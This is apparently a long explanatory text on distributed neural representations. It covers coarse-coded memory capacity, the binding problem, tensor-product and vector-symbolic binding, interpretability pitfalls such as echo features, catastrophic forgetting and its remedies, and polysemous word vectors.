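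Rosenfeld and Touretzky tested their analysis on DCPS, a network by Touretzky and Hinton that applied if-then rules. Its working memory had 2,000 units and held triples of letters from a 25-letter alphabet, so there were 15,625 possible triples. Each unit had three randomly chosen sets of six letters, one for each position, and responded to all 216 triples that matched them. With a 1 per cent risk of a ghost, the measured capacity was 48 triples, compared with 51 from the formula for random receptors.

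Rosenfeld and Touretzky concluded that arranging the receptive fields by letter reduced capacity only slightly. The comparison probably understates the reduction, because the patterns in DCPS all had about 28 units. For random patterns of exactly 28 units, the same kind of calculation gives a capacity of about 65.

They also found that one large memory is more efficient than two small ones if the designer does not know which symbols will occur together. Across the range they examined, a single memory needed 25 to 50 per cent fewer units than two memories with the symbols divided randomly between them.

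Similarity between patterns helps a code generalise but reduces its capacity. For a symbol memory, Rosenfeld and Touretzky considered any close resemblance between two patterns generally undesirable, since it makes ghosts more likely. Rumelhart and McClelland's model of English past tenses relied on such resemblance. Each of its 460 units responded to a combination of phonetic features in three successive sounds, so words that sounded alike had overlapping patterns, which allowed the model to generalise to verbs it had not seen. Its units could also be described in terms of sound, whereas a unit in DCPS responded to an arbitrary collection of letters and had no simple interpretation.

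None of these calculations explained how a network could find a good code for itself. In a passage of the 1984 report that appears in the online discussion *Distributed Representations (1984) by Hinton*, Hinton listed choosing the patterns among several very hard problems and set aside how a network could learn them. The 1986 book included learning procedures that began to address the problem.

Later work showed that training could produce units of this kind. O'Reilly and Busby (2001), in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, trained a network to answer questions about two objects on a four-by-four grid. Many of the 200 hidden units between its input and output came to respond to combinations of object, location and spatial relationship. After training on about a quarter of the possible inputs, the network answered about 95 per cent of questions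 correctly when familiar objects appeared in new locations.

O'Reilly and Busby emphasised that 200 units could encode more than 62,400 different inputs. But that figure counts whole scenes, each a combination of the same 128 on-off inputs, so a layer of 200 units could distinguish them all without representing more features than it has units.

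## Why do distributed patterns become ambiguous when combined?

A layer that represents an object by its properties can fail to represent which properties belong together when a second object appears. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early neural network called the perceptron, described this difficulty in 1961. Martin (2021), in *Selectivity in Neural Networks*, recounts Rosenblatt's example of a layer whose four units stand for "triangle", "square", "upper half" and "lower half". The layer can represent one shape and its position, but if all four units are active, the triangle may be above the square or the square above the triangle.

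Researchers now call this ambiguity the binding problem. A red square with a green triangle, for example, activates the same four property units as a red triangle with a green square.

In papers from 1981 and 1986, the neuroscientist Christoph von der Malsburg discussed a closely related failure, which became known as the superposition catastrophe. It occurs when a blend of patterns no longer shows which patterns made it up. For example, combining 1100 with 0011 gives 1111, but so does combining 1010 with 0101, so 1111 alone is not enough to identify which pair is present.

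Many authors use "superposition catastrophe" and "binding problem" interchangeably, and Martin presents Rosenblatt's shapes as a case of the superposition catastrophe. The difference matters because adding units can solve the superposition catastrophe but not the binding problem.

### Why extra units do not solve the binding problem

Suppose an object's pattern is the sum of a colour vector c and a shape vector s. For two objects,

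(c₁ + s₁) + (c₂ + s₂) = (c₁ + s₂) + (c₂ + s₁)

The two sides describe different scenes, but they are equal for any choice of vectors. Even if all four vectors are orthogonal, so that a later unit can read every property without interference, the sum does not record how the properties were paired. For five objects, each with a different colour and shape, the colours and shapes could be paired in 5! = 120 ways, all with the same sum.

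In the superposition catastrophe, the ambiguity comes from the particular patterns used. Adding a fifth unit that is active only for the first item changes that item's pattern from 1100 to 11001. The first blend then becomes 11111 and the second 11110, so they can be told apart. An extra unit for "red" would not distinguish the two scenes of coloured shapes, because both contain red.

Ambiguity also depends on the type of unit. With on-off units, combining 1100 with 0110 gives 1110, and so does combining 1010 with 0110. If the units add their inputs, the two combinations give different blends, 1210 and 1120.

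The superposition catastrophe is therefore a matter of degree. Different sets of large, sparse patterns rarely produce the same blend, so Rosenfeld and Touretzky's coarse-coded memory could hold about 50 symbols at once with little risk of a ghost. But a memory that reliably lists the items present still needs a way to record how they are related.

### Using the timing of activity

Von der Malsburg proposed that the brain might use timing to group properties. The units for "red" and "square" would fire together, and those for "green" and "triangle" would fire together a moment later, in a repeating cycle. The network could then represent any combination, even one it had never encountered, without a dedicated unit for it.

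This limits how many objects the network can represent at once, because each needs its own part of the cycle. If a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds and each group needs 5 milliseconds, only five objects fit. If two objects are red, the "red" unit has to fire in both time slots. Neurons in distant parts of the brain would also have to stay in step for as long as the objects remained in memory, perhaps several seconds. It is unclear how they could do so without direct connections.

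The method also needs later units that can detect which inputs arrive together. A standard artificial network cannot use it because its activations have no timing within a step.

### Units for combinations

Another remedy is to give each combination its own unit, such as one for "red square" and another for "green triangle", so that the two coloured scenes activate different units. The same approach works for whole items. In an example from the University of Bristol, names such as Monica and Joey have separate units, which can be active together without ambiguity.

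Giving each combination of properties its own unit requires many more units, which is the objection Feldman raised against using one neuron per concept. In his example, six properties with ten values each need only 60 property units, but a million combination units. Separate units also prevent automatic generalisation, for instance from red squares to red triangles.

Using units only for pairs of properties reduces the number to 1,500 in this example, since there are 15 pairs of properties and 100 combinations of values for each pair. But pairs are not always enough. Consider these two scenes, each with four objects:

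| Scene 1 | Scene 2 |
|---|---|
| Large red square | Small red square |
| Small red triangle | Large red triangle |
| Small green square | Large green square |
| Large green triangle | Small green triangle |

Both scenes contain every combination of colour and shape, colour and size, and shape and size. All twelve pair units are active in both, so the scenes are indistinguishable.

Coarse coding can further reduce the number of units, because each unit can respond to several combinations. O'Reilly and Busby's network learned units of roughly this kind. But the patterns for different combinations then overlap, so blends can again be ambiguous.

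### Tensor products

In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a general method for binding distributed patterns by multiplying them. To bind a colour vector x to a shape vector y, the network forms their outer product, xyᵀ, and represents it in a grid of units. It represents a scene with several objects as the sum of the objects' outer products.

For example, let red and square both be (1, 0) within their own groups of units, and let green and triangle both be (0, 1). The two scenes produce different grids:

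| Scene | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Red square and green triangle | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Red triangle and green square | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Multiplying a grid by the vector for "square" retrieves the square's colour. The first grid gives (1, 0), the vector for red, and the second gives (0, 1), the vector for green.

Each property in this example has its own unit, so the grid consists of combination units. The method also works when the colours and shapes are distributed patterns, but each unit in the grid then helps represent many combinations.

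The mathematics is the same as in Kohonen's matrix memory, with colours as the data and shapes as the keys, but Kohonen stored the products in connection weights, whereas Smolensky represented them as activations. The same crosstalk occurs if the vectors for "square" and "triangle" are not orthogonal, so asking for the colour of the square returns red mixed with some green.

The main drawback of this method is the size of its output. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that binding two vectors with n entries each produces a grid with n² entries. Binding two vectors with 1,000 entries each takes a million units, and binding the result to a third vector of the same size takes a billion.

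### Binding without making the vectors longer

Later methods keep the result the same size as the original vectors. They belong to a family called vector symbolic architectures, which represent symbols as long random vectors. Frady and colleagues explain that these models superpose patterns to represent a set of symbols, and use a separate binding operation to link particular symbols, such as a property and its value.

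Tony Plate's method, circular convolution, compresses the outer product by adding up groups of its entries. For the vectors (a, b, c) and (d, e, f), it reduces the nine products to three sums:

(ad + bf + ce, ae + bd + cf, af + be + cd)

To find what was bound to a given vector, the network applies a related operation that approximately reverses the convolution. The result is a noisy copy of the other vector, so the network has to compare it with a list of known vectors and choose the closest.

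The noise is considerable even with only one pair. For long random vectors, the recovered vector has a dot product of about 0.71 with the correct one after scaling both to length 1. This falls to 0.5 when the blend contains three pairs, and it keeps falling as more are added. The method can still work because an unrelated vector with 1,000 entries typically has a dot product of only about 0.03 with the result. But the network needs a separate memory of the possible answers.

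Pentti Kanerva's method uses vectors of zeros and ones. In the version that Wattenberg and Viégas describe, the network rearranges the entries of one vector and then compares it with a second. The result has a 1 wherever the two differ and a 0 wherever they match.

For example, to bind 1100 to 1010, the network might move the last entry of 1010 to the front, shifting the others one place to the right. This gives 0101. Comparing 0101 with 1100 and marking each difference with a 1 produces 1001. Comparing 1001 with 0101 in the same way recovers 1100. Because only the second vector is shifted, swapping the two original vectors usually gives a different result.

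Given one member of a pair, a network can recover the other exactly if the vector stores a single pair, but only approximately if the vector combines several. According to Wattenberg and Viégas, storing and decoding information effectively this way requires extremely long vectors.

### Does ambiguity lead networks to learn local codes?

These remedies are designed rather than learned. Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2014), in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations*, argued that when a network has to learn to hold several items at once, the risk of ambiguous blends pushes it towards local codes. They proposed this as a reason why some neurons in the cortex respond so selectively.

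They trained recurrent networks, in which the hidden units also receive their own previous activations as input. Each network received a list of words one at a time, then had to activate the output units for all the words together, regardless of order. According to Martin, each network had 200 hidden units, every word had three letters from an invented alphabet of 30, and separate networks learned lists of one, three, five or seven words.

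One set of simulations used a vocabulary of 30 words, which can form 4,060 sets of three words and about two million sets of seven, so longer lists create many more blends that the network has to distinguish. The researchers also varied how much the input patterns overlapped by having each word activate one input unit, three units (one per letter) or nine units (three per letter).

A hidden unit counted as local for a word if its activation for that word differed from its activation for every other word by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such units became more common as the lists grew longer and the input patterns overlapped more. In the hardest condition, with seven-word lists and nine active input units per word, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a local unit.

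The other set of simulations used 300 words, more than the number of hidden units. No hidden unit was selective for a single word, but some responded selectively to a single letter. The numbers below are averages over five networks per condition:

| Words per list | Accuracy | Letter-selective units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 | 95% | 6 |
| 5 | 80% | 28 |
| 7 | 20% | 28 |

The networks trained on one-word lists developed no letter-selective units. This fits the researchers' explanation, since a single word has no other words to blend with. But the networks trained on seven-word lists got only a fifth of them right, so their selective units had not solved the problem.

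Martin also objects that the researchers tested the trained networks' hidden units with only one word at a time. A unit that responds selectively to the letter *n* in the first word of a list might respond to something else later in the list, in which case it would not be a general detector for *n*.

### Replies in defence of distributed codes

Before the 2014 experiments, Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut had shown that a distributed code could support this kind of memory. Their 2006 network recalled lists of letters in order by superimposing the letters' patterns in a hidden layer of 200 units. In *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information*, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues (2015) accepted that the network's code was distributed, but noted that Botvinick and Plaut had not tested the network on new items.

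Distributed codes were supposed to be particularly good at generalising to new items. Bowers and colleagues therefore trained networks on lists of up to nine words, drawn from vocabularies of 30 or 300 words, and tested them on words they had not seen. They stopped training when a network could recall about half of its six-word lists, which took 3 million trials for the small vocabulary and 15 million for the large one.

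Both networks recalled familiar words. The network with the large vocabulary also did very well on new words, while the one with the small vocabulary failed almost completely. Only the large-vocabulary network had local units, so the researchers concluded that local codes could support generalisation as well as memory.

The same experiment weakens the claim that a network needs local codes to avoid ambiguous blends. The network with the small vocabulary remembered familiar lists, but according to Martin it had no local units, even when the researchers lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1.

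Martin questions whether the other network's code was local. The network had 33 letter-selective units, and removing one reduced accuracy by an average of 25 per cent on words containing its letter. If that unit alone had represented the letter, the loss should have been far greater. This suggests that less selective units also contributed, and that the selective unit was part of a distributed code.

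Two later studies, which Martin also discusses, show this more clearly. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on product reviews and found that the activation of one of its 4,096 units predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92.3 per cent accuracy. Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest replicated the finding in 2019. They then removed 4,000 units, starting with the most predictive, and the rest still predicted sentiment almost as well. Groups of 100 randomly chosen units usually did better than the sentiment unit alone.

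Martin failed to replicate the 2014 result. He used the same kind of words and the same number of hidden units, but different software and training settings. With the original settings, his networks could not learn seven-word lists from the large vocabulary. With the settings that worked, none of his networks developed units as selective as those in the original experiments. Longer lists did not increase selectivity, and the larger vocabulary reduced it.

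He could not fully explain the discrepancy. One possible factor is the size of the initial random weights, since he found that networks with large initial weights had more selective units even before training. His test was also stricter, because he measured the units' responses during complete lists. The replication shows that networks can hold several words at once without local units, but it was not exact, so it does not rule out the original result.

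### What the problem means for superposition of features

A network that superposes features represents its input as a sum, so both problems apply to it. Sparsity helps with the superposition catastrophe by limiting interference between active features. But it does not solve the binding problem, because a red square with a green triangle produces the same readouts as a red triangle with a green square.

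A network could avoid this ambiguity by treating "red square" as a feature with its own direction. This would require fewer units than a local code for combinations, because nearly orthogonal directions can far outnumber the units. But the network would still need to learn the relevant combinations, and a large catalogue of them would be harder for researchers to interpret.

Elhage and colleagues set binding aside in their 2022 work on toy models, whose inputs were lists of feature strengths with no objects for the features to belong to. Wattenberg and Viégas brought the issue back to interpretability two years later. They argued that to fully understand a network, researchers needed to know how it combined its features as well as what the features were. For instance, adding the vectors for "duck" and "capybara" gives the same result whether the duck is on the capybara or the capybara is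 on the duck.

Their survey covers tensor products and vector symbolic architectures, but also a simpler method that may suit transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each token (a word or part of a word) and uses attention layers to move information between tokens. To represent an ordered pair of vectors x and y, a network could multiply each by a different fixed matrix and add the results:

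r = Ax + By

If A and B are random matrices that preserve length and angles, the same feature points in a different direction depending on whether it came from x or y. The network can therefore represent a red square and a green triangle without confusing their colours. Each matrix acts as a slot for one object, although both slots share the same units. Each additional object adds feature directions and therefore increases interference.

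### Consequences for finding features

Interpretability researchers often look for features with dictionary learning, which finds a set of directions and approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Wattenberg and Viégas warn that binding could make the results misleading. If a network has m features and two slots, dictionary learning may find 2m directions, two for each feature. They call these duplicates "echo features". If the binding uses tensor products, there could be as many as m² directions, one for each pair of features.

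This makes it harder to measure superposition by counting directions. A layer may have more directions than dimensions partly because it represents the same concepts in several roles.

Echo features could also mislead researchers who try to change a network's behaviour, because the direction that best predicts a behaviour may be the wrong one for controlling it. Suppose a transformer layer uses a matrix A to add information about the previous token to the current one. If v is the direction for toxic content in the current token, Av is the direction for toxic content in the previous one. A researcher who looks only at the last word of a prompt might find that Av predicts toxic output. But subtracting Av would not remove toxic content from the current token, and that content may have more effect on the next word.

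Other combinations might be too rare for dictionary learning to find. It could detect "inspiring" and "architecture" separately but miss a direction for "inspiring architecture" if the phrase rarely appeared in the data. Wattenberg and Viégas call such hidden features "dark matter".

They acknowledge that these arguments are conjectural and often rest on idealised networks. The evidence they cite from trained networks is mixed. In 2018, Tom McCoy and colleagues found signs of tensor-product structure in recurrent networks. In 2022, Martha Lewis and colleagues looked for similar mechanisms in CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with largely negative results.

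Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found a different mechanism in language models in 2023. Part of each token's vector acts as an identifier, and the model links two tokens if their identifiers are close. The identifiers may be effectively random from one text to the next, so they need not correspond to any fixed concept, and a search for directions with a consistent meaning could overlook them.

The feature catalogue that Trenton Bricken and colleagues published in 2023 may contain duplicates. It has one feature for prepositions in scientific or statistical texts and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. To test whether binding produces such duplicates, Wattenberg and Viégas suggest looking for a single matrix that turns many features into their apparent copies.

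## Why does new learning overwrite old learning?

The networks that learned whole lists of words received the same words repeatedly throughout training. If training switches to new material without repeating the old, a network can lose the old material almost immediately. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named this catastrophic interference. They suspected that it came from storing everything in the same set of weights, which also lets a network generalise and tolerate damage.

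### Sums and word lists

McCloskey and Cohen trained their network with backpropagation, which calculates how each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. They first trained it on the 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 4 + 1 and 1 + 7. Once it got all of these right, they trained it only on sums that involve adding two. *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks* (Murre, 1992) reports that its score on the first set was 57 per cent after one run through the second set and 30 per cent after another. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, a 1999 review by French, reports that the score fell to 20 per cent within five trials, 1 per cent after five more, and zero by 15 trials.

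The two accounts differ on whether the second batch included 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which belong to both sets. If it did, the network would still have been practising two of the ones problems, so a score of zero is easier to explain if these problems were left out.

The network had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Three adjacent units represented each digit, so neighbouring digits shared two of their three units. If one more unit represented addition, 4 + 1 and 4 + 2 shared six of their seven active input units but needed different answers. The network could learn both batches, and did so easily when the sums were mixed together.

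The second experiment copied Barnes and Underwood's 1959 study of human memory, which McLaren (1993) describes in *APECS*. People learned to answer each of eight nonsense syllables with an adjective, such as "regal" for *dax*. They then learned new adjectives for the same syllables until they got more than 90 per cent right. Afterwards they could still recall about half of the first list.

McCloskey and Cohen's network received a syllable and a signal indicating which list the syllable was on. After even minimal training on the second list, the network lost nearly all of the first. Changing from local to distributed input codes made no difference. A local code does not separate the lists in this task, because the unit for a syllable such as *dax* is active in both. When McCloskey and Cohen alternated between the lists, the network learned both perfectly.

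Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, studied whether networks could tell familiar items from new ones. He trained his networks to reproduce each item at their output, presenting the items in sequence. They rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned others. Further learning also did not steadily improve their ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse. In 1995, Sharkey and Sharkey analysed an extreme case, in which a network learns so many patterns that it can copy any input and therefore treats everything as familiar.

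### How a weight change disturbs an old answer

A single linear unit is enough to show the mechanism. Its output for an input a is the dot product w·a, where w is its list of weights. Suppose it has already learned a₁ and now trains on a₂, for which the correct output is t₂. The standard error-correcting rule changes the weights by

Δw = η(t₂ − w·a₂)a₂

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The same change shifts the output for a₁ by

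Δw·a₁ = η(t₂ − w·a₂)(a₁·a₂)

The first bracket is the error on the new item and the second is the overlap between the two inputs. If the inputs are orthogonal, the old answer stays the same however long the unit trains on the new item. It also stays the same if the unit already gives the right answer for a₂.

For example, suppose both inputs have length 1 and the unit should output 1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂. The unit starts with zero weights, is trained on a₁ until its output is exactly right, and is then trained on a₂ in the same way.

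| Overlap, a₁·a₂ | Output for a₂ before training on it | Output for a₁ after training on a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.44 |

In the last row, the old answer has changed sign, although the unit could have given both correct answers. If a₁ is (1, 0) and a₂ is (0.8, 0.6), the weights (1, −3) produce 1 for a₁ and −1 for a₂. Training on a₂ alone stops at (−0.44, −1.08) because those weights already give the correct answer for a₂, and no training example corrects the answer for a₁.

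Crosstalk in the outer-product memories of the 1970s depends on the same dot product, but these memories weight old and new items equally. With these two inputs, such a memory would have the weights a₁ − a₂ and would output 0.2 and −0.2, which are weak but have the right sign. Error correction instead makes the newest output exact, however much error this adds to earlier ones.

French noted in his 1991 paper that learning one new input could wipe out everything a backpropagation network had learned, even when the network was far below its theoretical capacity. He called this "crosstalk with a vengeance".

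In a network with a hidden layer, the output units receive the hidden activations, so the relevant overlap is between hidden patterns. That overlap is usually large. According to Murre, about half the hidden units in an ordinary backpropagation network are active for any given input. Two unrelated patterns in a layer of 50 units would then share about 12 active units.

### French's overlap explanation

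French claimed that overlap between distributed representations directly causes catastrophic forgetting, and that reducing the overlap would reduce the forgetting. He measured the overlap between two patterns by taking the smaller of their activations at each hidden unit and averaging these values over the layer. For the patterns (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0, 1, 0.2), the smaller values are 0.2, 0, 0.9 and 0.1, so the overlap is 1.2/4 = 0.3. For on-off patterns, the overlap is the dot product divided by the number of units.

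His remedy, activation sharpening, concentrates each hidden pattern in a few units. It adds these steps to ordinary training:

1. Pass the input forward and find the k most active hidden units.
2. Calculate a sharpened pattern, in which each of those k units moves a fraction α of the way towards 1 and every other unit moves the same fraction of the way towards 0.
3. Treat the difference between the two patterns as an error, and adjust the weights from the input layer to reduce it.
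4. Carry out a normal training step on the whole network.

With k = 1 and α = 0.2, one round of sharpening would turn the hidden pattern (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3) into the target (0.68, 0.4, 0.32, 0.24). Over many rounds, most units become nearly inactive. Backpropagation makes only small changes to the weights into and out of an inactive unit, so new learning disturbs fewer of the weights that older items use.

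French tested the method on a network with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. The network learned eleven associations, then a new one. He then tested it on one of the original eleven and counted the training cycles it needed to relearn that association. The averages below come from 20 runs, and he stopped any run that reached 500 cycles.

| Hidden units sharpened | Cycles to relearn |
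|---|---|
| None (standard backpropagation) | 330 |
| 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 53 |
| 3 | 175 |
| 4 | 326 |
| 5 | 346 |

The overlap between hidden patterns was generally smaller in the conditions with faster relearning, as French had predicted. But the table measures how quickly the network recovered. The network still did very badly on the first test after the new association, when the largest error on any output unit was almost always above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1.

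French suggested choosing the smallest k that gives enough distinct sets of active units. With eight hidden units, there are only eight ways to choose one unit but 28 ways to choose two, so two is the smallest k that could give each of the twelve associations its own set. Two was also the best setting in the experiment. If the number of items is unknown, he recommended setting k to roughly the logarithm of the number of hidden units. He took this rule from Willshaw's 1981 work on crosstalk, so the link between his remedy and the sparse patterns of the associative net is documented.

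Murre analyzed Ratcliff's first simulations and traced nearly all the forgetting to hidden overlap, which supports the overlap explanation. But as few as two shared active units could almost completely erase an earlier pattern, which fits poorly with French's suggestion that interference is directly proportional to overlap. Murre also found that sharpening often risked preventing the network from learning at all, because the patterns within a single list could still overlap.

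In Murre's simulations, increasing the hidden layer from 5 to 20 units made recall slightly worse. He explained that if about half the units are active regardless of layer size, two patterns have more opportunities to share units in a larger layer.

### What less overlap costs

The representations in a look-up table do not overlap, so it cannot generalise. French therefore wanted "semi-distributed" representations, with enough overlap to generalise but not enough to cause catastrophic forgetting. He expected sharpening to reduce generalisation somewhat, and left the size of the reduction to later study.

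Two existing models limited the overlap between representations. Pentti Kanerva's Sparse Distributed Memory has a million storage locations and writes each item to about 1,000 of them. New items do little damage to old ones until the memory is nearly full, at somewhat under 100,000 items. ALCOVE, a model of how people learn categories, gives each hidden unit a limited receptive field. Wider fields make its representations more distributed and increase interference, while very narrow fields make its representations local.

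According to French's review, experiments had confirmed some of the drawbacks of sparse hidden codes by 1999. The codes reduced forgetting, but the networks generalised less well to new examples and were worse at telling items apart. Patterns can also be separated without making them sparse. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, a workshop summary, describes French's later technique of prototype biasing. A second network learned a prototype for each target output, and training pulled the hidden pattern for each new item towards its prototype. These patterns were distributed but well separated, and forgetting fell significantly.

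There is also evidence that generalisation does not require every unit to be broadly shared. Bowers and colleagues trained short-term memory networks on a large vocabulary, and the networks recalled new words even though they had units selective for single letters. The researchers also cite an earlier model of reading aloud that pronounces unfamiliar words using hand-wired units for the links between letters and sounds. A new word shares some of those units with familiar words, so the patterns for whole words overlap even though the units are local for letters, and generalisation comes from that overlap.

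McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly proposed in 1995 that the hippocampus learns new events quickly, using sparse patterns that barely interfere with one another. The neocortex then gradually learns these events from the hippocampus, using overlapping patterns that capture what many experiences have in common. This would explain why people usually forget gradually, but it relies on adding a second memory system rather than finding a single code that suits both kinds of learning.

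### Remedies that leave the overlap in place

The linear unit can also reach the right answer by training on the old item again. Suppose it alternates between a₁ and a₂, learning each one fully before switching. The overlap remains 0.8, but each round shrinks the error on a₁ to 64 per cent of its previous size. After ten further rounds the error falls from 1.44 to about 0.02, and the weights approach the solution (1, −3). Overlap slows learning here but doesn't prevent the unit from retaining both items.

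Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the addition experiment in 1989 and found that the network relearned the forgotten ones sums faster than it learned a new set. Some of the old learning had survived in the weights even though the answers were wrong. They then trained a network with rehearsal, which mixes old items into new training. They introduced the twos, threes and fours in overlapping stages while the network continued to practise the ones. In the fifth stage they dropped the ones, and the network still answered between 12 and 13 of the 13 correctly. After 35 passes of training without the ones, it averaged 11.8.

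Murre examined which old items a network should rehearse. His networks learned ten random patterns one at a time. Without rehearsal, they ended up reproducing the early patterns worse than an untrained network would have. Rehearsing the four most recent patterns alongside each new one helped, but hardly more than learning the patterns in two blocks of five. Rehearsing three or four patterns chosen at random from all those learned so far worked much better, with no more rehearsal in total.

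Murre argued that rehearsal, like the other successful methods, works mainly by making hidden patterns more orthogonal. This is plausible for a network that can change its hidden layer, but his paper does not measure the hidden patterns under rehearsal. The linear unit cannot change its inputs, so rehearsal must work differently in that case. It brings the old error back into the training signal, and the unit settles on weights that suit both items. Both effects could occur in a larger network.

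Rehearsal can work without the original items. In 1995, Anthony Robins fed random inputs to a trained network and recorded its outputs. These pairs, which he called pseudopatterns, roughly describe what the network has learned. Mixing them with new items greatly reduced forgetting, though less than rehearsing the real items did. French, and separately Ans and Rousset, later built pairs of networks that used pseudopatterns to transfer knowledge between a learning area and a storage area, and both systems forgot gradually.

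Reducing the other factor in the formula, the error on the new item, can also protect old learning. McRae and Hetherington found in 1993 that interference disappeared if they first trained a network on a random sample from a highly structured set of items. French explains in his review that new items then closely resemble what the network has already learned. If the network already answers them nearly correctly, there is little error to correct, which could explain the lack of interference even though similar items should overlap more and might therefore be expected to do more damage. Pretraining may also separate the hidden patterns, so this result does not isolate one cause.

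The same reasoning applies to the original sums. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* proposes that the network forgot because it treated addition as a set of patterns to recognise. The paper suggests an architecture that can learn the addition procedure instead. For such a network, 4 + 1 and 4 + 2 use the same rule, so practice on the twos can help with the ones.

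Overlap is therefore an important cause of catastrophic forgetting, but the damage also depends on how large the network's errors are on the new material and whether training on the old material continues. None of this establishes superposition of features, because the eleven associations stored in French's eight hidden units were whole patterns, like O'Reilly and Busby's scenes, and not separate features.

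### Many models in one set of weights

Random signs can also keep dense patterns nearly orthogonal, as in the keys of a matrix memory. CHARM and TODAM, two convolution-based models of human memory, represent items with positive and negative values that average zero, and they forget gradually. French designed his measure of shared activation for activations between 0 and 1, whose products cannot cancel.

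In *Superposition of many models into one* (2019), Brian Cheung and colleagues reduced forgetting by giving each task its own context, a fixed transformation of the inputs to a layer, rather than by making the network's activity sparse. In the simplest version, the context is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each input. Forgetting had by then carried over to much larger networks, and *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still described deep networks as almost completely lacking the ability to learn continually.

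Let C₁ be the operation that multiplies the inputs by the signs for task 1, and C₂ the same for task 2. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights each task needs, one matrix can hold both:

W = W₁C₁ + W₂C₂

To use the first model, the network applies C₁ to its input x before multiplying by W. Applying the same signs twice cancels them, so the result is

WC₁x = W₁x + W₂C₂C₁x

The first term is the output the first model would give on its own. In the second term, the other model receives an input with scrambled signs, so its output is noise. Suppose the input has 10,000 entries, each either 1 or −1, and each model's weights are all the same size and give an output of size 1 when their signs match the input's. Each other model then typically adds noise of about 0.01, the same as the crosstalk between two random-sign keys of that length. A hundred other models together add about 0.1.

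In practice, the network trains the shared weights on one task after another, switching contexts each time, rather than learning the models separately and adding them afterwards. The formula for the linear unit shows why this protects earlier tasks. If both tasks use the input (1, 1, 1, 1), its dot product with itself is 4. If task 1 leaves the signs alone and task 2 multiplies them by (1, −1, 1, −1), the transformed inputs have a dot product of 0, so training on one task leaves the answer to the other unchanged. Random signs achieve this approximately when there are many inputs.

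Cheung and colleagues also tried contexts that rotate the whole input vector or multiply each input by a complex number. They tested the method on sequences of image-recognition tasks. In one sequence, every task used handwritten digits but shuffled the pixels in a different fixed order, so learning a new order would normally overwrite what the network had learned about the previous one. They reported that many models could share the same weights, and that each could go through thousands of training steps without seriously disturbing the others. But the network has to be told which task it is performing, because the wrong context retrieves the wrong model.

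In their 2022 paper on toy models, Elhage and colleagues described Cheung and colleagues' work as superposition at the level of models, a slightly different idea but closely related to their own. Cheung and colleagues wanted to stop tasks from overwriting one another, whereas Elhage and colleagues studied how a single model represents its features. The interference also arises differently, because an unused model still adds noise through the shared weights, while an inactive feature adds nothing to a layer's activations.

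Elhage and colleagues suggested that the two ideas can be connected by treating each model as a group of features that occur together and never occur with features from another group. They compared this with their own experiment, in which correlated features had orthogonal directions within each group, while the directions of different groups overlapped.

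## How did word vectors come to be read as sums of word senses?

Cheung and colleagues fitted many models into one set of weights. Word vectors raise a similar problem on a smaller scale, because a word with several meanings has only one vector. A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers, often 300, that represents a word. Algorithms such as word2vec and GloVe calculate each word's vector from the words that occur near it in large collections of text. Words with similar surroundings, such as *hospital* and *clinic*, receive similar vectors. But *tie* has the same vector whether it means a drawn match or a piece of clothing.

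In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that differences between word vectors can carry meaning. Subtracting the vector for *queen* from the vector for *king* gives roughly the same result as subtracting *woman* from *man*, so the shared difference is a direction for gender. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) note in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning* that the individual entries of most word vectors have no such meaning.

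Some researchers had tried to produce word vectors whose individual entries meant something. In 2012, Brian Murphy and colleagues built sparse vectors with no negative entries from word co-occurrence statistics. Trifonov, Ganea and colleagues summarise the 2012 argument in *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018). It appealed to how people plausibly represent concepts, and held that a code should cover a wide range of features, but that a few key features should be enough to characterise each item. In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues converted existing word vectors into sparse ones. They wanted vectors that worked better in other language tasks, and did not try to separate the meanings of ambiguous words.

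### The vector for "tie"

In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) proposed that an ambiguous word's ordinary vector already contains the word's meanings, added together. They released a preprint in January 2016 and published a revised version in a journal in 2018. At the time of the preprint, many researchers thought a single vector could not capture polysemy, the property of having several meanings. One 2015 paper called word embeddings "by their very nature unable to capture polysemy".

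The word *tie* can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something. Suppose writers had used a different spelling for each sense, so that the algorithm produced three separate vectors. Arora and colleagues claimed that the actual vector for *tie* is close to a weighted sum of these three:

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃)

Real texts do not label word senses, so nobody has the sense vectors on the right. In the preprint, the researchers therefore made their own ambiguous words by picking two words at random and treating every occurrence of either as an occurrence of one new word. They then calculated a vector for the new word, keeping all other words' vectors fixed. Since they already had vectors for the two original words, they could check whether the new vector was a weighted sum of those two.

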